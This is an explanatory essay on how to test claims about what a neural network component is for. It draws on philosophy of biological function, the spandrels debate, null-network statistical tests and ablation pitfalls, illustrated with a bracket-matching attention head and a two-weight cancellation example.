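# Just-so stories in interpretability: how to test claims about what a neural network component is for

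## What it means to say that a component is for something

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the inside of neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out how they arrive at their outputs. An automatic process called training, rather than a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numbers that make a network work, and researchers then try to work out what its parts do. They often report their findings as functional claims, which are statements about what a part is for, such as recognising French text or keeping track of who did what in a sentence.

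Biologists and philosophers know that claims about function are ambiguous. "Claws are for catching mice" can mean that cats now catch mice with their claws, or that cats have claws because claws helped their ancestors catch mice. Only the historical reading explains why the claws are there, and watching a cat hunt does not establish it. Biologists use the term "just-so story" for a plausible account of what a thing is for that comes without a test that could have refuted it. The term comes from Rudyard Kipling's children's tales of how the leopard got its spots, and Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made the complaint famous in their 1979 paper on the spandrels of San Marco. A researcher who sees part of a trained network doing something useful and concludes that the part is there in order to do it risks telling a just-so story too.

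### The parts of a network

The smallest parts of a network are its neurons. A neuron takes in numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. In many networks, the activation is zero whenever the sum is negative. The weights and a few similar numbers are the network's parameters, and they determine everything the network computes.

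Most language models also contain attention heads, which move information from one place in a text to another. For each word, a head scores the relevance of each earlier word and copies information mainly from those with the highest scores. Engineers decide how many heads a model has but not what each one does, which the model learns during training.

The activations of many neurons at a given moment form a list of numbers, or a point in a space of many dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that researchers take to represent one property of the input, such as being in French. Neurons, heads, features and groups of these are all components, and a circuit is a set of connected components that carry out one task together.

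*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how a language model learns. The model splits text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and estimates a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares the estimate with the token that actually came next and changes the parameters to make that token more probable in that context. Training is meant to lower a number called the loss. For a single token, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of one hundredth gives a loss of about 4.6.

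The method that lowers the loss is gradient descent. For every parameter, the training program calculates how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly; the list of these rates of change is the gradient, ∇*L*. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

*s* → *s* − *η*∇*L*

Here *s* stands for the current parameters, and *η* is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Each step uses a fresh random batch of training text, which is why the usual form of the method is called stochastic gradient descent.

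The starting values of the parameters are also random. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a training run, so two different seeds give two independently trained networks. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at any point in training. In an ablation, researchers overwrite the activity of one component of a trained network, for example with zeros, and measure the loss again. The ablation effect is the loss with the component removed minus the loss of the intact network.

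### Two senses of function

The heart pumps blood and makes a noise. Most people would say that pumping is its function and the noise is a by-product. Philosophers have two main accounts of what it means to say that something has a function.

Robert Cummins gave one account of function in "Functional Analysis" (1975). To explain how a system does something, one breaks the system into parts and says what each part contributes. That contribution is the part's causal-role function. In an explanation of how blood circulates, the heart's function is to pump. This account does not refer to the past, but it does make a part's function depend on which capacity the investigator wants to explain. In an explanation of how a doctor detects a faulty valve with a stethoscope, the noise the heart makes has a causal role too.

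On the other account, which Larry Wright argued for in 1973, to state a thing's function is to say that it exists because of something it does. A heart has to exist before it can pump, so its own pumping can't explain why it exists. Ruth Millikan (1984) and Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, appealed instead to what past hearts did. Hearts exist today because past hearts pumped, which helped the animals that had them survive and reproduce. The selected-effect function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Pumping is therefore a function of the heart, while making noise is not, because the noise did not help hearts spread.

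In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016), the philosopher of biology Justin Garson names three things that a theory of function should account for, and he holds that the selected-effect theory accounts for all of them. Such a theory should separate functions from lucky accidents. A nose helps its owner breathe and holds up glasses, but only breathing is a function. The theory should also show how a function can explain why a trait exists, and it should allow for malfunction, where a trait has a function it can't perform. The selected-effect theory allows for malfunction because it bases function on history, and a heart in cardiac arrest still has the ancestry it had the day before. In the causal-role sense, function depends on what a trait can do now, so a crushed kneecap that no longer lets the knee extend no longer has that function.

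Garson and many other defenders of selected effects accept that biologists use both senses in different contexts. It is a mistake, though, to treat evidence for one sense as evidence for the other. Critics said the ENCODE project did this when it estimated how much human DNA is functional.

A thought experiment illustrates the difference between causal-role and selected-effect functions. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* describes a man who forms by chance in a swamp, with no ancestors and no past. The counterpart for networks is a file of random numbers that happens to match a trained model weight for weight. The file would have all of the trained model's causal-role functions but no selected-effect functions.

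### Four claims about one attention head

Suppose that a language model reads and writes computer code, and that one of its attention heads is active whenever a bracket is still open. A researcher who says that the head is "for" matching brackets could mean any of the following:

- The correlation claim: the head's activity goes together with a property of the input. It is high when a bracket is open and low otherwise.
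- The current-effect claim: the head's activity changes the output. If someone overwrites it, the model more often writes the wrong closing bracket.
- The origin claim: training built the head because of that effect. Better bracket matching lowered the loss, and this is what moved the head's weights into their present arrangement.
- The maintenance claim: training keeps the head because of that effect. If matching brackets stopped lowering the loss, further training would dismantle the head or turn it to other work.

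The current-effect claim is about causal-role function. The origin and maintenance claims are both about selected-effect function, at different points in the head's history. The correlation claim is about neither kind of function, because a head may carry information about brackets that no later part of the network uses.

The reason something first came to exist can differ from the reason it persists. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives the example of Play-Doh, which its manufacturer first sold as wallpaper cleaner. After children began to play with it, the company sold it as a toy and improved it by adding colours and moulds. Play-Doh was made to clean wallpaper but is still sold because children play with it. Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi, in *Selection is Inescapable*, describe a similar change in the evolution of the eye. Simple light detectors came first. When the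 patch of detectors folded inwards, it also became sensitive to the direction of the light, at first only as a useful side effect. Once selection had favoured the fold for that sensitivity, detecting direction became its function.

The same could have happened to the bracket head. Its weights may have first formed because the head helped to pair quotation marks, with bracket matching coming later and now doing most to keep them in place. Or training may have built the head for brackets, and the head stayed after another took over the job because nothing pushed its weights elsewhere. Christie, Brusse and colleagues report in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?* that biologists and philosophers have argued over whether a trait's initial spread or its recent selection should define its function. For networks it seems better to ask separately why a component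 formed and why it persisted, because checkpoints make it possible to study both periods. A claim about maintenance can only concern the last part of training, because the weights stop changing when training ends.

History may also leave open exactly what a function is. Toads snap at small, dark, moving things, which in their surroundings are flies. The function of the toad's visual state could be to detect flies or to detect small, dark, moving things. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports Jerry Fodor's objection that if the two always coincide, selection cannot favor one over the other. "Matches round brackets" and "finds the most recent unclosed symbol" could likewise coincide throughout a body of training text. The training history would then not support an origin claim that picks one of these descriptions over the other.

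### Whether a selection process needs reproduction

Neural networks do not reproduce, so the origin and maintenance claims could never be true of them on the strictest version of the selected-effect theory. But the theory's proponents usually allow natural selection or "some other similar process", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. Several philosophers have counted training as such a process with little argument. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) says that the function of an arrangement of weights depends on its role in minimising the loss during training, just as the function of a mental state depends on what evolution selected it for. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious, but see some initial promise in the idea because training has selected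 how a model responds to its inputs.

Whether the comparison holds depends on what makes a process selective, which Garson has worked out in the most detail. His generalized theory does not require a trait to reproduce. It defines a function of a trait as an activity that caused the trait either to reproduce more or to last longer than its rivals in a population. He calls lasting longer than rivals "differential retention".

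Garson's main evidence comes from the brain. Synapses, the connections between neurons, compete with one another even though they do not reproduce. In the 1960s Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye. Over the following months most neurons in the visual cortex, which normally respond to both eyes, came to respond only to the open one. Disuse alone could not explain the change, because kittens deprived in both eyes kept their normal two-eyed responses. The active synapses must have driven out the inactive ones. A surviving synapse is still there because it carried visual information when its rival did not. On Garson's view, carrying that information is the synapse's function, which it acquired within the life of one animal.

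According to Garson, philosophers accept natural selection as a source of functions because it accounts for accidents, explanations and malfunctions. Garson argues that competition among synapses accounts for them equally well, so anyone who accepts natural selection as a source of functions should also accept competition among synapses.

It is difficult to say when a trait that helps something last thereby has a function. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks their hardness is for resisting the waves. Garson at first replied that the rocks don't form a population, because the wearing down of one makes no difference to the others. Critics then proposed a pile of rocks that grind against each other. Garson answered that members of a population must interact with many others, not just their neighbours, and that in a pyramid of ten rocks only 18 of the 45 possible pairs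 touch. The critics then proposed rocks in a tumbler, which meet this condition because every rock hits every other.

In a later paper, Garson conceded that he had to revise the definition of a population. He now defines it as a group of individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects because each one's use of a shared resource changes how much the others can use. Animals around a waterhole meet this condition, unlike rocks in a tumbler.

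One of Garson's negative examples matters as much for neural networks. By Hebb's rule, a connection between two brain cells grows stronger when one frequently activates the other. Garson denies that this process creates a new function by itself, because selection requires something to lose out, and Hebb's rule can strengthen what is useful without that happening.

### Gradient descent as selection

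Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, sets weaker conditions that require neither reproduction nor a population. A system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary at random over time, some of its states last longer than others, and each state is about as stable as the states just before it, so that gains can build up. Changes that make the system less stable are soon replaced, so the changes that remain tend to be those that made it more stable.

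Arthur's example is a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each and a target phrase. At one guess per second, spinning all the wheels for every guess would take about 10²⁵ years to hit the phrase. If each correct letter stays in place once found, it takes about ten minutes. There is only one lock and it never reproduces, but the process still finds a phrase that random guessing could not. Arthur shows that natural selection in a breeding population is a special case of the same three conditions. A sieve does not meet them, because it filters a fixed stock of items and generates no new variation.

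Arthur then applies the conditions to a neural network under stochastic gradient descent. The parameters vary from step to step, but they change more slowly as the gradient shrinks near the optimum, so good settings last longer. A small learning rate keeps each state close to the one before. Arthur admits that the variation is not purely random, because the gradient directs it. He compares this with selective breeding, where selection still takes place even though a breeder steers the variation. He offers the application, which covers barely two pages, mostly to stimulate ideas.

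One objection is that gradient descent differs from selection as most biologists understand it. Selection starts with existing variants and keeps some but not others. Gradient descent works on one network at a time, with no pool of slightly different networks to accept or reject. It computes each step from how small changes to the weights would affect the loss, without first trying those changes.

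Selection on small random mutations can move a network, on average, in the same direction as gradient descent. Suppose a network with parameters *s* has fitness *F* = −*L*, where *L* is its loss. Suppose also that each copy of the network has a tiny random change *δ*, equally likely in every direction, and survives with a probability that rises with its advantage, *F*(*s* + *δ*) − *F*(*s*). For tiny changes this advantage is approximately *δ*·∇*F*, so changes along the gradient survive slightly more often than changes against it, and sideways changes cancel out. The average surviving change therefore points along ∇*F*, the direction of gradient descent on *L*. This result requires vanishingly small mutations and a fixed fitness function. It also concerns only the average direction, since random mutation scatters the steps of selection and random batches of text scatter those of gradient descent.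 Unlike selection, gradient descent involves no competition between actual variants.

That is a real obstacle by Garson's standard. Gradient descent seems more like Hebb's rule than like the competition in the kitten's cortex, since it can strengthen a useful connection without weakening any other. But one can look for the population inside the network. A model's heads are all of one type, and they arguably compete for a shared resource, the error that remains. When one head makes the right closing bracket highly probable, the loss on that token falls close to zero, and so does the part of the gradient that would have pushed other heads to learn the same thing.

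That resembles Garson's waterhole, but only loosely. A head that loses the race stays in the model, because the engineers fixed the number of heads, and it loses only a chance to change. The comparison is better where training also shrinks every weight a little at each step, a common technique called weight decay. An arrangement of weights that no longer reduces the loss then fades, while training keeps restoring one that does.

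Arthur's version has a problem similar to the one with the rocks. He defines an adaptation as a feature value that makes the system's state last longer. Consider a neuron that outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative, and suppose a training step leaves that sum negative for every input. The neuron now contributes nothing, its weights receive no gradient, and without weight decay they may stay the same for the rest of training. Under Arthur's definition, being switched off seems to count as an adaptation. A selected-effect function therefore requires more than lasting a long time, because the component must last as a result of something it does to reduce the loss.

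### What the dispute means for the origin and maintenance claims

If gradient descent is cumulative selection, both claims can be literally true of an attention head, and both are about its history. The origin claim requires that bracket matching lowered the loss while the head was forming and that the resulting gradient shaped its weights. The maintenance claim requires that the effect on the loss holds the weights in place. Stable weights alone are not enough, as the switched-off neuron shows. If a head's random starting weights already matched brackets and training left them alone, the head would be closer to the product of a sieve. The origin claim would then be false, even if the maintenance claim were true.

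If a component's purpose depends on competition inside the network, claims about that purpose compare the component with others. Saying that training built a head for brackets then means that the head reduced error that other heads would otherwise have reduced. A researcher can test this by suppressing the head during training and checking whether another head tends to take over handling brackets.

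If selection requires rival networks that actually exist, no component gets a selected-effect function directly from gradient descent. Its purpose could then come only from outside the network. Millikan's theory allows for derived functions, which a thing inherits from whatever produced it, and Hundertmark and colleagues point out that artefacts can get functions this way from their designers' intentions. Engineers use gradient descent because it lowers the loss, so whatever it builds in doing so would inherit that purpose. But every component that training shaped would have the same general purpose. To establish that a particular head is for matching brackets, one still has to show that it lowered the loss by matching brackets.

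Each of these answers leaves the researcher with the same causal question: did a past effect of the component lead training to produce or keep it? The philosophical dispute is about whether to call this "selection" if the answer is yes, and it does not change what would count as evidence. For a network, one can take a component's selected-effect function to be the past effect that explains why training produced or kept it.

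Even a correct answer may leave out much of the explanation. Christie and colleagues argue that selected effects explain traits only under restrictive assumptions, and not when selection changes the conditions under which a trait is useful. This must be common in networks, because gradient descent changes all the components at once and the value of each depends on the others. For example, the bracket head may have begun to lower the loss only after an earlier layer started marking open brackets. Saying that the head arose because it matches brackets would then identify the right effect but not explain why the head arose when it did.

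## Explanations read off a finished network

Whether training produced a component because of what it does depends on what happened during training. Yet most functional claims come from researchers who examine a network after training and infer its history from what they see. Evolutionary biologists often have to work the same way, and they have argued since the 1970s about when to believe such inferences.

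### Spandrels and bluebirds

The central dome of St Mark's in Venice stands on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Any dome on rounded arches produces these spaces, and the mosaicists decorated the ones they found. Each of the four spandrels holds a mosaic of an evangelist, with a man below him who pours water into the narrowing corner. The picture suits the space so well that a visitor might think the architect made the space for it. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) uses this example to show how a good fit can mislead.

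Gould and Lewontin thought many of their colleagues made this mistake with organisms. These biologists divided an animal into traits and explained each trait as natural selection's best solution to some problem. If a trait looked badly designed, they called it a compromise between competing demands, which kept selection as the explanation. Gould and Lewontin accepted that selection was the most important mechanism of evolution. In *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould later described their target as the idea that selection accounts for everything in the form of organisms.

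Gould and Lewontin also complained that when one adaptive story failed, biologists usually looked for another instead of asking whether the part was for anything at all. For example, biologists first explained the zigzag edges of some clam shells as a way to strengthen the shell, and later as a sieve that keeps out large particles. Gould and Lewontin accepted that the later explanation might be right.

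They also objected to explaining a part's origin by its present use. A museum in Boston told visitors that *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny front legs to get up from a lying position. Perhaps it did, but its ancestors had longer front legs, so an explanation must account for why the legs shrank. They may have shrunk as a side effect of changes in growth that enlarged the head and hind legs. Biologists can test this by studying how body proportions change with size.

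Their most detailed case was a study of mountain bluebirds by David Barash. He put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning male attacked the dummy and was also aggressive towards his mate. He did much less of both after the eggs were laid. Barash concluded that males guard against raising another male's young, a danger that has passed once the eggs are there. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the male might have recognised the dummy from the first time. Barash could have separated the two explanations by showing some males the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid.

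When other researchers repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates. They suggested that replacement females might be scarce in this species, so a male that drove his mate away would risk not finding another. They concluded that both studies agreed with evolutionary theory. But if the theory fits both the attacks and their absence, neither result counts as evidence for it.

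### The defence of adaptive hypotheses

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr agreed that many adaptive explanations lacked support. In *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, Mayr (1983) blamed the practice of dividing organisms into ever smaller traits and looking for a separate purpose for each. He saw nothing wrong with asking what a trait is for, or with trying a second hypothesis after the first has failed. Scientists studying bird navigation had done this when they investigated the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell in turn.

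Mayr also argued that questions about purpose are fruitful. Asking why veins have valves helped William Harvey discover that blood circulates. Without such questions, Mayr thought, physiologists would probably still not know what the thymus or the pituitary gland does.

He gave examples of adaptive hypotheses that could turn out to be false. If competition explains why two species of Galápagos finch on the same island have different beaks, then beak size should correlate with the size of the seeds each prefers and vary with which other finches are present. Fleas are an even better example. Unrelated fleas that live on the same kind of host have evolved similar bristles, which match the host's hair so closely that a specialist can glance at a new species of flea and predict some characteristics of its host. Barash's explanation made no prediction that could so easily be wrong.

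Biologists can also make an adaptive hypothesis precise with an optimality model. They calculate which behaviour would work best under assumed benefits, drawbacks and limits, and compare the answer with what animals do. A mismatch means that some assumption is wrong, so the model tests the biologist's understanding of the animal's situation. It needn't show that selection always finds the best solution. *Optimality models & the test of adaptationism* (Orzack and Sober, 1994) describes the idea that selection will overcome any genetic or developmental constraint on an important trait. Many optimality models do rely on this idea, which is close to what Gould and Lewontin disputed. According to *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008), most population biologists have since absorbed the criticisms of adaptationism, and the models remain useful whether or not adaptationism survives.

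Both sides wanted hypotheses that a test could refute, but they disagreed about which to try first. Mayr argued that one can probably never prove that chance produced a trait, but can make selection probable by showing that it would have favoured the trait. He concluded that biologists should try explanations by selection first and turn to chance only when all of them have failed. Gould and Lewontin had already objected to this way of thinking because people can always come up with another adaptive story, so biologists may never get to the alternatives.

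### The same charge against interpretability

Naomi Saphra, a computer scientist who studies how language models change during training, applied the criticism to her own field in 2023. Her essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, uses its title as a name for methods that look only at the final state of a network. She compares them to an old European belief that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest felt honoured and fed the chick out of hospitality. Without knowing the cuckoo's evolutionary history, people would have found it hard to see that the bird was being tricked.

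Saphra lists several ways a network could end up with a component it does not need. The component may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because it did something early in training that no longer matters. Early in training, language models behave much like simple programs that predict the next word from the last few, and they acquire other linguistic patterns later. A component that served the early strategy could outlast it. Other components may be side effects of training that never had a use, and some may have mattered mainly as a step towards something else, like the light detectors that came before the eye.

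In one of Saphra's examples, researchers found that language models give similar internal representations to words that are close together in the grammatical structure of a sentence, and took this as a sign that the models work with grammatical structure. But words that are grammatically close also tend to occur together, like "football" and "match", so a model that had only learned which words go together could produce the same pattern. Saphra thinks the grammatical explanation holds for some models, but she bases this on their training, during which they learn short-range patterns first and learn longer ones more easily when these can build on short familiar phrases.

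She nearly told a just-so story herself. Her co-authors had trained many text classifiers with different seeds and found that the finished networks fell into separate clusters that handled unfamiliar text differently. They suspected that each training run had become trapped in one region of parameter space. But the clusters could equally have been stages that every run passes through, with some runs slower than others. When they looked at checkpoints from during training, they found that networks near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it over time, although some other networks moved to the better cluster.

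In her Gradient essay, Saphra advises repeating analyses of a finished network on several checkpoints, though she does not ask for this in every case. Researchers don't need to know a neuron's past to show that it is active when some property is present. Causal claims need experiments as well as observation. Saphra gives good reasons to expect vestiges and side effects in networks, but she does not estimate how common they are.

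Saphra restated the argument two years later in an interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. She said that most researchers ask how a model works, while she asks why it works that way. Suppose a neuron is active when a model is about to write French, and raising its activation produces more French. In the terms used for the bracket head, this supports the correlation and current-effect claims, but for Saphra it doesn't explain why the model works as it does. She mentioned neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to a single class of picture, such as cats. These neurons look essential, but networks perform better when researchers stop them from developing during training.

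### From a list of examples to a purpose

Researchers most often arrive at such a story by running a large collection of texts through the network, recording how active a neuron is on each, and reading the texts with the highest activations to find something they share. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as one of the standard ways to interpret the parts of a circuit. If nine of the top ten texts are about court cases, researchers call the neuron the "law neuron", and soon they say it is "for" recognising legal text.

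Each step adds something that the data do not contain. The top ten texts provide little evidence about the thousands on which the neuron was moderately active. The reader chooses the name from everything the ten texts have in common, and a person who expects to find a theme will usually find one. The final step turns a description of when the neuron is active into a claim about why the network has it, and the list provides no evidence for that claim.

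The name a researcher gives a neuron can also depend on the collection of texts. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two scores, one for how strongly a sentence relates to law and one for how much it resembles a question. In a collection of questions from the public, the sentences that activate the neuron most will stand out for being about law, since all the sentences are questions. If the collection is court judgments, every sentence is about law, and the top ones will stand out for being questions. Two researchers could read equally carefully and choose different names, and neither name would describe the sum the neuron computes.

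In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported a real case of this kind in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of the language model Google released in 2018. The sentences that most activated one of BERT's neurons seemed to share a clear meaning, but the apparent meaning changed when the researchers switched to another dataset. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which reviews such failures, describes it as a case where a neuron only appears to encode a concept.

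BERT is old by the field's standards, and many researchers have since stopped treating single neurons as the natural unit, partly because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Gould and Lewontin described a similar problem with the human chin, which has a name but results from the interaction of two growth fields in the jaw. Biologists who treated the chin as a separate thing reached a conclusion about its origin opposite to the one most biologists now accept.

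Many interpretability researchers now look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that they train on the activations of the first. It takes a list of activations *x* and computes a much longer list *f*, in which no entry is negative. From *f* it then produces an approximation *x̂* of the original activations. In a common version, training minimises

|*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

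The first term penalises errors in the approximation. The second penalises active entries, with *λ* setting the strength of the penalty, so that most entries are zero for any given text. Each entry of *f* corresponds to one direction in the original network's activity, and researchers treat these directions as candidate features.

Sparse autoencoders may give researchers better units to study, but researchers still commonly name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, so these explanations can have the same weakness as earlier ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites several studies in which features found by sparse autoencoders failed to carry over to new data or tasks. It also cites a 2023 study in which concept-based explanations depended heavily on the dataset used to find them.

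More than one explanation can fit a network's behaviour, even when researchers have complete access to the network and choose their data well. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly.

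The researchers also compared the network with two algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other checks whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. Both matched the network perfectly, and both correctly predicted the results when the researchers changed its internal activity. In all, they found 159 perfect matches. Nobody can do a full count like this for a language model, because it has far too many possible circuits. But the experiment shows that even in a very simple network, more than one explanation can fit perfectly.

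Lists of top examples are still useful because they suggest hypotheses, and Mayr's defence of adaptive thinking applies to them as well as to Harvey's question about valves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts exploratory work from the standards it proposes, because such work is meant to produce hypotheses. It is a mistake, however, to publish such a hypothesis as a finding.

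### Null networks

Mayr wanted biologists to try explaining a trait by selection first because they could hardly ever prove that it arose by chance. Biologists can't rerun evolution without selection, but interpretability researchers can test their methods on a null network, which is known to lack the mechanism in question. The simplest kind has the trained network's architecture but random weights. If a method finds a convincing "law neuron" in the null network too, finding one in the trained network is poor evidence that the trained network learned anything about law.

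The idea has a famous precedent in brain research. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because it tested a great many places without correcting for those that would pass by luck.

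*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an equivalent experiment on a copy of BERT with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, each labelled as positive or negative. At every layer, they averaged the activations over each sentence, found the directions along which the averages varied most, and calculated how strongly each direction correlated with the label. Some of the correlations were statistically significant at the 5% level, although the network had never been trained.

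Chance can explain that result. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 reaches the 5% level, and about one in twenty of several hundred tested directions will reach that level by luck. The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests and did not expect the correlations to remain significant after it.

Their other result is harder to dismiss. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. On sentences held back from its training, the probe predicted the label better than one would expect for a network with random weights. This is probably because such a network still gives each word its own pattern of activity, and the average over a sentence retains traces of which words were in it. During its own training, the probe can then learn that the pattern for "awful" goes with bad reviews.

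Sparse autoencoders are open to the same problem. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) applied them to transformer language models with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that the autoencoders still recovered features that looked interpretable. Text has much structure of its own, and some of it probably survives random layers. A feature that is active on legal words may therefore reflect the texts more than anything the network has learned.

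### Testing a finding against null networks

The comparison can be made into a statistical test. A researcher chooses a score that measures how well an explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe, and calculates it for the trained network. The researcher then creates *B* null networks and applies exactly the same method to each. If *k* of them score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

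*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

The two added ones count the trained network among the candidates. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *B* + 1 scores, and if there are no ties, *p* is its place divided by *B* + 1. It has a 1/(*B* + 1) chance of coming first and a 2/(*B* + 1) chance of coming in the top two. So *p* is 0.05 or less by luck at most one time in twenty, however many null networks the researcher uses.

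The number of null networks limits how small *p* can be. With 20, *p* cannot go below 1/21, or 0.048, so the trained network must beat every one of them to pass at the 5% level. If one null network does as well, *p* rises to 2/21, or 0.095. With 100 null networks, the lowest value is 1/101, or about 0.01, and the trained network still passes if four match it.

This guarantee covers only one score. A researcher who tests 1,000 neurons separately should expect up to about 50 to pass by luck, the same problem as in the salmon study. Dividing the 5% level by 1,000 would solve it, but each neuron would then need a *p* of 0.00005 or less, which takes at least 19,999 null networks. The researcher needs far fewer null networks if each network gets a single score, that of its best neuron, and the trained network's score is compared with those of the null networks.

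*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tried the test on three sets of probes, with 100 null networks each time. The first set returned to film reviews, now with 1,000 sentences and a trained BERT model. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, so BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, but beating guessing was the wrong evidence for that claim.

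The second experiment tested whether probes could identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in 500 sentences. Here probes on the middle layers of the trained network did outperform those on the null networks, though by much less than they outperformed a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Probes on the other layers did no better than those on the null networks. Those layers may well contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the identity of the words, and random layers preserve it.

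In the third experiment, the researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from how Pythia-160M, a small language model, represented their names. This time the null networks kept the trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token before the first layer, and had random weights only in the layers above. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and after the random layers the figure fell to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. In the last layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations, but that number is large because the null networks differed so little from one another, and the gain itself could still be small. Most of the geographic information that the probes could read was already in the embeddings.

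The choice of null network determines what a researcher can conclude. Researchers can use a network whose weights are all random to test whether training mattered at all, or keep the trained embeddings to test whether the later layers added anything. They can also randomize the weights in a single block of layers, or use an early checkpoint to test whether the pattern appeared only later in training. Several of these controls require no new training and little computation.

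If the bracket head's activity follows open brackets more closely than the best head in any of 100 null networks, the researcher can be fairly confident that the pattern came from training. But this doesn't show that the pattern has a use, since it may be a side effect of something else that training produced. The spandrels of St Mark's would pass a similar test even if nobody had ever put a mosaic in them, because a heap of unworked stone has no spandrels.

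A pattern that also appears in a random network may still be useful to a trained one. Random networks preserve much of the information about which words are in a sentence, and a trained network could hardly predict the next word without that information.

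## Why a rise in loss after removal does not show why a component is there

Null networks cannot show whether a trained network uses a pattern, so researchers usually test this with ablation. If the loss rises when they overwrite the bracket head, they have good evidence for the current-effect claim, that the head lowers the loss in the trained network. But the rise does not show that the head exists because it lowers the loss.

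A rise in loss after removing a component does not show why the component is there. Removal compares two finished networks that differ only in that component. Gradient descent changes all the components at once, based only on how slight changes to the weights affect the loss, so it never makes that comparison. The network without the component may be unlike any network that existed during training.

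Biologists call a trait adaptive if it helps its owner now, and an adaptation if natural selection produced it because it helped. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, point out that a trait can be either one without the other. Reading is highly adaptive in modern societies, but humans did not evolve to read. The appendix evolved as a home for bacteria that break down cellulose, but humans no longer need it for that. A rise in loss after removal shows at most that a component is adaptive. The two examples suggest that this is neither sufficient nor necessary to establish why the component is there.

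### What the ablation effect measures

The size of the ablation effect depends on what researchers put in place of the component's activity, which may be zeros, the component's average activity, or its activity on another input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt the network's performance. Deletion removes information about the input that later parts of the network would otherwise receive. Spoofing gives those parts false information, so they process the input as if it were a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

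Li and Janson search for the constant replacement that does the least damage, to reduce spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences in which the model must work out which of two people received something. For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% of the damage that zeros did, so most of the damage measured with zeros came from the zeros themselves.

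Even a clean removal reveals little about how a component works. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examined attention heads that the model needed and that often contained readable information about the task. When the researchers moved the heads' activity from one prompt to another, the task did not reliably transfer. The paper concludes that necessity and transfer are different claims about a head, and both concern only what the head does now.

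### Two components that cancel each other

A network with two weights can show that a positive ablation effect may mislead us about a component's history. Let *z* be a signal that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The right answer is always 0, whatever *z* is. Component A adds *a*·*z* to the output and component B adds *b*·*z*, so the output is (*a* + *b*)*z*. The squared-error loss is (*a* + *b*)², because *z*² is always 1.

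Suppose the random starting values are *a* = 3 and *b* = −1, so that the loss starts at 4. The gradient is the same for both weights:

∂*L*/∂*a* = ∂*L*/∂*b* = 2(*a* + *b*)

Each step of gradient descent therefore moves both weights by the same amount in the same direction, so the difference *a* − *b* stays at 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes *a* from 3 to 2.6 and *b* from −1 to −1.4. The next takes them to 2.36 and −1.64. The sum shrinks towards 0, and the weights settle at *a* = 2 and *b* = −2, where the loss is 0.

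| Components present | Loss before training | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 0 |
| Only A | 9 | 4 |
| Only B | 1 | 4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

After training, removing either component alone raises the loss from 0 to 4, but removing both leaves it at 0. The network therefore needs neither component, although a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that it needs both.

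Throughout training, A only got weaker. Before training, removing A would have lowered the loss from 4 to 1, an ablation effect of −3. By the end, the effect is +4, because B now cancels the irrelevant noise that A still adds to the output. If B had been missing from the beginning, training would have shrunk A to 0.

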